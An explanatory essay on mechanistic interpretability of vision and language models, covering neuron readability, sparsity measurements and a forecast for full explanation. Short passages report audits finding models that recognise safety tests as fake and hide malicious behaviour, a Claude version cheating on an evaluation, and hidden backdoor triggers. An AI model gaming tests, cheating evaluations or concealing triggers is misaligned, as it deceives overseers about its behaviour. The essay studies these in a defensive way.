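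Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, starts from an ordinary model and divides up its weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) introduced the company's latest technique, adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights. It searches for a split in which the model uses only a few of the pieces for any one input. For example, if a layer consists of 100 pieces and the model uses three of them for a German sentence, a researcher should be able to remove the other 97 without changing what the model does with that sentence, and so has only those three to explain.

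Parameter decomposition works on attention as well as MLPs, so it could fill the largest gap in attribution graphs. The researchers consider it more or less ready for models that people care about, but the model they decomposed has 67 million parameters, about ten times as many as InceptionV1 and a tiny fraction of a current commercial model. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon participant got better results by retraining only one piece, which the technique had linked to German, than by retraining several. One small test is modest evidence, but it is the right kind, because retraining a piece that only appeared to be related to German would have worked poorly.

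### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces Anthropic's newest tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of words. The lens is meant to show the intermediate results of a model's computations rather than explain the computations themselves.

A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ spreads through the later layers and changes the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian describes these effects. The researchers averaged it over many positions and 1,000 texts:

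J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read a vector h from layer ℓ, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales it and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into word scores. Suppose h has two entries, 4 and 1. If the average effects on the score for "fake" are 0.5 and 0.1 per unit, "fake" scores 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1. If the average effects for "weather" are 0.1 and 0.3, "weather" scores 0.7, so "fake" ranks higher. Averaging picks out words that the vector makes more likely in general, including ones the model never writes in the text at hand.

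When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at the right moments, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In an experiment described in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, they also altered the representation of "Spanish" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Its answer to a question that depended on the language changed to "Victor Hugo", but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. The model used the representation the lens had found to answer questions, and it wrote the Spanish text by another route that the lens did not capture.

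These results are at levels 1 and 2. The lens can show that "Texas" is present between "Dallas" and "Austin", and researchers can swap it for another state, but the lens doesn't explain how the weights produced it. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the average contribute mainly noise. Their version groups similar activations, discards the groups that give poor readings, and finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

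### Finding and fixing faults

Safety researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would help detect dangerous behaviour. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in kinds of prompt that differed from their training examples. A linear probe learns one weight per activation from labelled examples and adds up the weighted activations. It takes far less compute and needs no list of features.

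*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also tested part of the main promise of autoencoders, which was to reveal things nobody had thought of. Comparing them only with probes might seem unfair, because a probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. Autoencoders initially looked good at exposing misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods. Averaged across datasets, autoencoder features also did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in every setting. The paper lists earlier successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each came from a single example, and not all the comparisons with other methods were rigorous.

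Audits of models have gone better. With the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's researchers found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in models undergoing safety tests. When they removed these representations, some models showed malicious behaviour that the tests had otherwise missed. In a model trained to write harmful code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The safety-test result is more valuable because it suggests that a model may pass a test partly by representing it as a test, which a tester who sees only the answers could easily miss.

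A related tool translates activations into English sentences. According to Bleeding Edge AI's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026), Anthropic used it to catch a version of Claude cheating on an evaluation, and later to diagnose a fault in the language of a model's output, which the company fixed in Claude Opus 4.6. This would be a practical success with a commercial product that vision research can hardly match. However, the account comes from a small news site and doesn't show that ordinary debugging would have failed.

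Barez and colleagues give reasons for caution about such successes. Prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than changing its activations does. Their survey also cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents audited other models, and current tools for reading activations gave the agents no clear advantage over testing behaviour alone. But it also cites models with deliberately hidden triggers that standard behavioural tests missed and researchers could detect from activations. As with image classifiers, the useful results come from levels 1 and 2.

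### Open problems in November 2026

In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe the belief that understanding models makes them safer as "largely untested". One of the technical problems they list is the amount of computing required. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and they call the same job intractable for the largest models.

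Many newer models have mixture-of-experts layers, which complicate experiments in a way that InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did not. These layers replace one large MLP with many smaller ones, from eight to more than 256, and use only a few for each token. If a researcher changes an activation to see what it does, the model may send the token to different experts in later layers. The experiment then can't easily separate the effect of the changed activation from the effect of using different experts.

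Researchers also have no agreed way to tell when an explanation is finished. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third, as addition does with numbers. One team published an account of the algorithm these networks use in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third showed that both had missed something. These networks are tiny and their task has an exact mathematical description, so explanations of Claude will probably need at least as much revision.

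### Ahead of vision, and behind it

Language research is ahead of vision research in coverage. Automated methods have described hundreds of thousands of neurons and tens of millions of features in language models, compared with about 3,000 neurons in InceptionV1 and 6,600 features in three vision transformers. The descriptions are uneven in quality, but researchers can now look up a concept in a commercial model and usually find something. Language research is also ahead at level 2. Replacing Texas with California in the middle of a computation is a more demanding test than removing a snow detector and measuring the drop in accuracy on ski resorts, because researchers have to predict a specific new answer.

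At level 3 the order is reversed, and image classifiers are ahead. The curve circuit that Olah rebuilt by hand comes from an ordinary image classifier, while the comparable explanations in language come from two-layer models, toy networks trained on arithmetic, and transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. Nobody appears to have rebuilt a similar piece of a commercial language model. The attribution graphs of Claude cover more but in less depth, because their weights belong partly to the transcoder.

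Some of this gap exists because language researchers mostly chose to study large models that were already in use. But language features are also inherently harder to study. Researchers could test a curve detector with drawings of curves at every angle, but there is no comparable set of test inputs for a feature that represents Texas, and the model computes that feature across many layers and from several earlier words.

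Neither field has reached level 4. The 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced often gives a different output from the original, but it uses one fixed set of features for all prompts. The vision transformer circuits differ for every photograph, so in this respect the 18-layer model is closer to what Goh asked for.

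## The dispute over readable neurons in language models

Cammarata's October 2026 essay begins with InceptionV1, but the debate it set off was mostly about language models. If Cammarata is right that the early evidence for superposition was misread, researchers can study a language model's neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder.

This is the most direct recent attempt to apply a lesson from vision to language. But the lesson isn't enough on its own, because researchers also had evidence from language models themselves that neurons were hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic's rater could not guess what the median neuron did. In the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used in the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. His case therefore depends on whether re-examining neurons in language models produces different results.

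### The Qwen3-32B audit

Cammarata and his colleagues audited Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They counted "poles" rather than neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, but a neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.9, so the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. The neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations change the residual stream in opposite directions. Each sign is called a pole of the neuron. Shone and Dunlap show, for example, that the Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" does so through its negative pole.

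In these preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Counting poles is reasonable, but it makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with one clear job at each sign counts as two clean poles even if the two jobs are unrelated. If the clean poles were distributed at random, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have two of them.

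The percentages depend on several other choices, which Cammarata discusses in a note. An important one is how weak an activation can be before the auditors ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose the 20 passages that activate it most strongly are about the Titanic, the next 80 are about other voyages, and the next 200 are about steam engines. An auditor who reads the first 20 will find one job, one who reads 100 will find one job with an offshoot, and one who reads all 300 might count two or three.

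Auditors also have to decide what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He sees the overall score as a rough guide, and kept it in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without a number.

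The auditing tool made mistakes too. It judged context only from the text before a token, so it listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata says that apparent exceptions almost always turn out like this. He may be right, but rechecking only the apparent exceptions can only raise the score. A fair score would also require an equally hard search for hidden second functions in the neurons that seemed to have only one.

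### Three tests of neurons

In the companion paper of 10 November, Tigges and colleagues tested the claim more formally. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, for three ways in which neurons could fail as units of explanation. Single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, so that the real units would be groups of neurons or directions. Each neuron might respond strongly to too many things for a short description to cover. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active.

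The first test concerned sparsity. In each layer, the experts used for a token contain 4,096 neurons. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss, which is the model's prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

A random set of axes would fail this test. If someone rotated the 4,096 activations at random, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet's neurons, the new values would approximately follow a bell curve. The strongest 320 would then account for only about 38% of the sum of the squared activations, so keeping only those would throw away most of the signal. The result is therefore evidence that neurons are natural units for the model, but it doesn't show that people can understand them.

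The second test examined how many roles a neuron has. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and how later neurons use it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the others had only a few modes. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for "tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

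They also ran random-direction baselines, the control that Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2013. The size of the difference between neurons and random directions matters because any grouping method finds some number of groups, and a small number for neurons is impressive only if random directions have more. The paper's abstract gives scores for neurons but not how much they differ from the scores for random directions.

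For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers then gave each description to another model and checked what it could do with it:

- It could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could predict strong activations token by token. When the researchers removed a neuron and put these predictions in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
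- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most convincing, since a wrong description would be unlikely to beat 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, but it is better evidence about a neuron's strongest activations than about its weaker ones. The detection score is less impressive than it looks. Random text rarely mentions anything close to Colorado, so even the vague description "American states" would do well, and telling Colorado from Utah would be much harder. A detector also raises many false alarms when strong activations are rare. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage will flag about 50 wrong passages for each correct one.

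Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provide support from outside Goodfire. They used the Jacobian lens to see which words a neuron's output promotes. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. These results differ slightly in scope from the 90% figure because they concern what a neuron adds to the model's output, and a neuron can promote one concept in response to several unrelated inputs.

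### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) made a similar measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and published the results on the forum LessWrong on 28 November as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

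The share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew in all four families of dense models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
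| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, reading the explanation of a single token would take about 400 hours at five seconds per neuron. This probably overstates the problem for any particular question, because the test keeps everything that affects the model's predictions, including grammar and punctuation, while the circuit behind one answer may use far fewer neurons. Still, as models get larger, they become sparser in percentage terms but harder to read in full.

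inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 320 out of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, omits Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active for every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can also look selective because of how the tokens are sorted. A component called the router assigns each token to particular experts. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will activate most strongly on numbers, whatever the neuron computes. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means, a standard method for sorting similar items together, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of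 the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

None of this tests the 90% figure, which is about meaning rather than sparsity. The group says a labelling study of that claim will follow.

### How much damage is a 2.9% rise in loss?

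A 2.9% rise in loss may be more harmful than it sounds, because losses are hard to judge on an ordinary scale. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this point about sparse autoencoders two years before the Goodfire papers. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers seldom made this clear because they reported the loss rather than the equivalent computing power.

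The 2.9% rise in loss from zeroing the weak neurons can undo much of a model's training, because much of the loss can never go away, since nobody can predict text perfectly. To take invented but plausible numbers, suppose a model's loss is 2.0, better training could remove only 0.3 of it, and this removable part shrinks by 10% each time the computing power doubles. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, which brings the removable part to about 0.36. A model trained with half the computing power would have 0.33, and one with a quarter would have 0.37. Zeroing the weak neurons would therefore be like training with roughly two thirds less computing power.

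Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, agreed with Bushnaq in the same thread that researchers should convert losses into computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the point seemed true but warned that the right conversion is usually hard to find. Their comments, from 2024, were general and did not address Cammarata's essay. But they suggest that weak activations, where neurons are hardest to describe, matter more than the figure of 2.9% implies.

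### The critics and the replies

One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

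The same summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting includes three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

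Potts's first complaint was fair in October, when Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis. It is less fair to the work published in November, which includes measurements that other groups can repeat. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study of whether neurons are useful for safety work, partly answers his second complaint, that the problems are no easier. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

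The more interesting results came from comparing a model's neurons before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours the training had introduced. Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge would not reveal whether the knowledge was hidden or removed. These are practical benefits, even if ordinary trained classifiers are still better at detection.

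Nanda objects partly because he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). His objection also fits the turn to practical safety work that he, Smith and their colleagues made in 2025, when they decided to measure progress with empirical feedback. By that standard, a better description of a neuron has little value until it helps someone solve a problem.

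Another objection is to the texts on which researchers test their descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar text have not yet met that aim. The post proposes testing them on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

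This seems to me the most useful objection, because Goodfire could run the tests now. There is also reason to expect problems. When Anthropic's researchers traced a disguised request for malicious software, their graph showed almost nothing but error terms for the disguised words. A graph built from neurons would have no error terms, since neurons are part of the model, but the neurons' descriptions may fail on the same text.

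Cammarata has accepted some of the criticism. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that the finding has limits and is not a full solution. He also said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Clean neurons with tangled connections

Cammarata and the supporters of superposition may both be partly right, because a transformer can store features in more than one place. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical well-trained model compresses features in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Her claim applies to models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

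She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Correcting the errors that compression causes among the neurons would probably not be worthwhile. And when Goodfire's method split a model's weights into simple pieces, it found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

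The second reason follows from the design of a transformer. Suppose a model has 60 layers with 20,000 neurons each, and a residual stream of 5,000 numbers. All 1.2 million neurons have to communicate through those 5,000 numbers. With 240 neurons for each number, they can't all have a private channel.

If Linsefors is right, researchers will find individual neurons fairly clean but will struggle to work out how neurons affect each other. Turner, Wu and Batson describe this difficulty in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They hold the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but argue that even perfect features would leave a problem in the connections.

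A researcher can find the direct connection between two units by taking the dot product of the vector the first writes to the residual stream and the vector the second reads from it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers. A Texas neuron writes (1, 0), a neuron for state capitals reads (0.8, 0.6), and a neuron for soup recipes reads (0.6, −0.8). The connection from Texas to capitals is 0.8, which makes sense. The connection from Texas to soup is 0.6, but only because two dimensions are too few to keep all three neurons separate. If no text ever activates both the Texas neuron and the soup neuron, the connection between them does nothing, but a researcher who looked only at the weights would think it important.

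Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Anthropic had already observed that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a real model small enough to study, and scored each connection on how strongly it affects the output and whether that effect helps. If researchers could reliably identify these weights, they might remove them and leave the circuits the model actually learned.

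### Ninety percent readable, 0.01% understood

The two numbers in this dispute differ by a factor of at least 9,000, but they apply to different levels of the scale. Cammarata's 90% mostly covers level 1, what a unit responds to, and covers some of level 2 where his team also considered what a neuron makes the model write next. Tigges and colleagues went further into level 2 by removing neurons and measuring what a substitute could repair.

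Hilton's figure makes sense as a claim about levels 3 and 4. Suppose we count only the weights that researchers have explained as thoroughly as the 50,000 in InceptionV1's curve circuit. In a language model with a trillion parameters, 0.01% is 100 million weights, as many as in 2,000 curve circuits. Nobody has explained nearly that much of a top model from its weights. By this count, "less than 0.01%" is a safe claim, and it would remain true even if every neuron had an accurate description.

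The main disagreement is over how much easier level 1 makes the rest. Cammarata expects that researchers who can read neurons will be able to study their circuits quickly, with AI agents running the experiments. In InceptionV1, readable neurons made it possible to study the curve circuit, but the team explained only a small part of the network that way before it moved on. In a language model, interference between connections could make it harder to get from readable neurons to circuits.

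Goodfire's simulation test could be extended to measure how far readable neurons are from explaining a whole network. When one neuron was removed, predictions from its description recovered 73% of the repairable damage, and only where the neuron was strongly active. Researchers could replace 10 neurons at once with predictions from their descriptions, then 1,000, then a whole layer, and measure how quickly the model gets worse. If the errors mostly cancelled out, descriptions of single neurons would be a large step towards Goh's standard of replacing the whole network. If the errors accumulated, as they did in Anthropic's attribution graphs, 90% of a model's neurons could be readable while the model remained mostly unexplained.

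## Turning the dates into a forecast

The histories of the two fields contain enough dates for a rough forecast, even without a test that replaces whole layers. We know when researchers reached most of the four levels in each field, so we can check whether work on language models is moving faster than work on vision did. The forecast depends less on these dates than on whether vision has reached level 4 and how much AI agents will speed up the research.

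### How long each level took

The table gives the first clear case of each level among the results described so far. The lags start from InceptionV1 (September 2014) for image classifiers and GPT-2 (February 2019) for language models. The lags in brackets start earlier, from AlexNet (September 2012) and the first transformer (June 2017).

| Level | Vision | Lag | Language | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
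| 1 | Crowd workers describe neurons, December 2014 | 3 months (2 years 3 months) | GPT-4 describes GPT-2's neurons, May 2023 | 4 years 3 months (5 years 11 months) |
| 2 | Removing neurons and measuring the damage by class, June 2018 | 3 years 9 months (5 years 9 months) | The "Mary and John" circuit, November 2022 | 3 years 9 months (5 years 5 months) |
| 3 | First circuits explained from the weights, March 2020 | 5 years 6 months (7 years 6 months) | Induction heads in two-layer models, December 2021 | 2 years 10 months (4 years 6 months) |
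| 4 | Retrained InceptionV1, October 2026, if it counts | 12 years 1 month (14 years 1 month) | Not reached | More than 7 years 9 months (9 years 5 months) |

Researchers reached the levels in the expected order in vision but in reverse order in language, where they explained attention heads in tiny models before they had a tool that could describe GPT-2's neurons.

This makes it risky to add vision's lags to language's dates. In vision, the retrained InceptionV1 came six years and seven months after the circuits that Olah and colleagues published in March 2020. Adding that lag to December 2021 gives July 2028 for language. Adding vision's whole lag to the date of GPT-2 gives March 2031, or March 2033 if the lag is measured from AlexNet. All three dates also depend on counting the retrained network as level 4.

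Which field looks faster depends on where we start counting. Vision took as long to reach level 2 from InceptionV1 as language did from GPT-2. Counting vision from AlexNet instead makes language look two years faster, while counting language from the first transformer makes it look 20 months slower.

At level 1, the lags can even be negative. Ten months before InceptionV1 appeared, Zeiler and Fergus published pictures of what AlexNet's neurons respond to. Barez and colleagues date the first readable neurons in recurrent language networks to 2015, four years before GPT-2.

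### A worked example for level 4

The following illustrative calculation, devised for this comparison, estimates the chance that researchers will account for a whole language model within n years.

1. Assume that researchers reach level 4 at a constant rate of λ per year, and that the rate is the same for both kinds of network. The chance of t years without success is then e^(−λt). At λ = 0.1, for example, the chance of ten years without success is e^(−1), or 37%.
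2. Add up the years of trying, E. Vision contributes 12.1 years, from September 2014 to October 2026, and language contributes 7.8, from February 2019 to December 2026. So E = 19.9.
3. Count the past successes, m. This is 1 if the retrained InceptionV1 counts and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Choose a prior, which says how plausible each rate is before looking at the record. The one used here is proportional to λ^(−1/2), a standard choice when little is known about a rate.
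5. Multiply the prior by the probability of the record, which is proportional to λ^m · e^(−Eλ). The result is a gamma distribution with an average rate of (m + ½)/E. That is one success in about 13 years if m = 1, and one in about 40 years if m = 0.
6. Average the chance of no success over all these rates. If future research is k times as fast as past research, n calendar years count as kn years of work.

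The answer is

P(within n years) = 1 − (E / (E + kn))^(m + ½)

For n = 5, k = 1 and m = 1, the fraction is 19.9/24.9 = 0.80. Raising it to the power 1.5 gives 0.71, so the chance of success is 29%.

| Speed of research, k | Vision's result counts (m = 1) | It doesn't count (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 11% |
| 2 | 46% | 18% |
| 5 | 70% | 33% |
| 10 | 85% | 47% |

The two columns don't describe quite the same event, because a forecaster has to judge both fields by one standard. Cammarata says he mostly understands his retrained network. Anyone who counts that as success in vision should also count an equally informal statement about a language model, and that standard is easier to meet. Under Goh's test of lossless replacement, vision hasn't succeeded. The 11% and 33% therefore refer to a full explanation in the strict sense.

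### Why the dates matter so little

Starting with AlexNet and the first transformer raises E from 19.9 to 23.6 years, which lowers the figures in the table by at most five percentage points. Counting the vision result has a larger effect, adding 18 points at k = 1 and 37 at k = 5. Raising k from 1 to 5 adds 23 points without the vision result and 42 with it.

In the formula, the earlier starts increase E by less than a fifth, whereas counting one success triples the exponent from ½ to 1½, and setting k = 5 turns five years into 25. Dating each result more precisely would therefore barely improve the forecast.

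The prior matters more than the dates too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend a similar formula for forecasters. They start from a prior proportional to 1/λ, chosen so that the answer doesn't depend on whether one counts in days or years. This prior gives no usable answer when nothing has happened yet, so they add one imaginary success to the record. The prior used above has the effect of adding only half of one. With Sevilla and Erdil's formula for a fixed period of observation, the four main figures become:

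| | m = 1 | m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 36% | 20% |
| k = 5 | 80% | 56% |

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short. Both conditions arguably hold for level 4. With no successes on record, the forecast depends heavily on the imaginary fraction of a success, so the difference between 11% and 20% means little.

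The same formula shows how much the vision record contributes to the forecast. Without it, E = 7.8 and m = 0, which gives 22% at k = 1. Adding vision as a success raises this to 29% if Olah's precedent holds. If the precedent fails, the forecast drops to 11%, because vision then adds 12 years of unsuccessful work to the record.

The weakest assumption is the constant rate, which implies that a year of research without success doesn't raise the chance of success the next year. Researchers now have tools and results they lacked in 2019, and the formula doesn't account for them. If reaching level 4 mostly requires accumulating explanations, the chance should rise each year even without help from AI. A constant rate is a fair description if level 4 depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

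### Olah's list of differences

Combining the two fields assumes that language models are about as hard to explain as image classifiers. In 2019 Olah listed the differences that critics usually raised: size, language, recurrence, reinforcement learning and planning. Researchers now have some evidence on each of these differences.

A model with a trillion parameters has about 150,000 times as many weights as InceptionV1, but the difference in size seems to have little effect on how readable single neurons are. Cammarata found his vision networks readable across a 300-fold range of sizes, which covers about half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. He also reports that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave results similar to the Qwen3-32B audit. Size matters at level 4, however, where researchers have to account for everything. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of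 neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

Language has been less of an obstacle than critics feared, at least for individual units. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons seldom add two unrelated concepts at once. It is harder to tell how much of a model's behaviour depends on small groups of neurons that people could explain.

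*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) measured this directly. For each prompt, the method estimates how much every neuron contributed to the prediction. It then links neurons that often contribute to the same prompts and splits the resulting graph into tightly connected groups, called communities. A community is necessary if switching it off substantially changes the next-token probabilities, and sufficient if those probabilities stay roughly the same when the researchers keep it and switch off the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

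In one case, six neurons and four "always on" neurons could stand in for all the MLP neurons in six layers. This preserved the model's predictions, though not perfectly. The median KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.053. That is about the divergence produced when the most likely word falls from 80% to 65% and the other words' probabilities rise in proportion. The paper also cites Feucht and others, who identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition.

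The communities cover a substantial fraction of prompts, but many remain unexplained. The search may have missed some groups, or the model may spread those computations over too many neurons for a small group to suffice. A better search would solve only the first problem, so the distinction matters for the forecast. Even the successes are at level 2, and they leave attention and the other layers running as usual.

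A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself at each step, but people have still managed to understand small ones. Besides the readable neurons of 2015, Barez and colleagues cite work from the 1990s that extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between them, which is close to the complete description that level 4 requires.

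Transformers are not recurrent in this sense, but each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. An answer of 1,000 tokens is a chain of 1,000 computations, and an attribution graph explains one of them. The difficulty is more the number of computations than a new kind of problem, although small errors would add up over a long answer.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is the least reassuring. Olah thought that some networks trained to play Atari games mostly lacked meaningful features, and Filan knew of nobody who had learned anything about go from the internals of a go program. Language models differ from these systems because they learn from text first. Alibaba used reinforcement learning in the later training of Qwen3-32B, and the model's neurons still seem readable. That is mild evidence that later training leaves the earlier concepts in place. It is weaker evidence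 about a future model that gets most of its abilities from reinforcement learning.

Research on how models plan has gone better than a critic in 2019 might have expected, since Anthropic's researchers could find and change the rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku was preparing. But each of those plans covered a single line of verse, and nobody appears to have traced a plan that an AI agent follows through hours of work.

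None of the five differences has stopped researchers at levels 1 and 2, but size and the unexplained prompts are reasons to expect slower progress at level 4. If language models were half as easy to explain as image classifiers, each year of work on them would count as half a year, both in the record and in the forecast. At k = 1, this would lower the chance from 29% to 20% if the vision result counts, and from 11% to 7% if it doesn't.

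### Labour

The calculation uses calendar years, but progress also depends on how many people are working. The Circuits project took very roughly nine person-years, and few people worked on InceptionV1 between 2021 and 2024. Many more researchers study language models. The survey by Barez and colleagues alone has 27 authors, more than the number of people active in the Circuits project's public channel in 2020.

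This larger workforce supports a higher k, which raises the forecast, but the extra people have already worked for years without reaching level 4, which lowers it. Suppose language research has used three times as much labour per year as vision research did. The record is then 12.1 + 3 × 7.8 = 35.5 vision years long, and the next five years count as 15. The chance of success in those five years is 41% if vision's result counts and 16% if it doesn't. Setting k to 3 without adjusting the record would overstate these chances as 57% and 24%.

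Researchers may also move away from level 4, as Neel Nanda's team did when it turned to practical safety work. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda now aims to pick up most of a model's concepts most of the time and to fill the gaps with other techniques. This is a sensible goal for safety work, but researchers who adopt it are no longer trying to reach level 4. If half the field adopted this goal and nothing else changed, k would be 0.5 even while interpretability as a whole was growing.

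### Models that keep changing

InceptionV1 stayed the same for 12 years, so anyone who wanted to check or extend an explanation could download the weights that Olah's team had studied. But companies release new language models before researchers have finished with the old ones. The projects listed on Neuronpedia include separate sets of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

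How much this matters depends on what the forecast is about. Researchers could reach level 4 for one fixed language model, such as GPT-2, no matter how many newer ones appeared. This would match the vision record, where the network studied is a modified version of a 2014 design. But people who want to know whether the AI systems they use are safe need explanations of current models. If explaining a model took three years and companies replaced it after one, research would always be behind, even with a method that worked every time.

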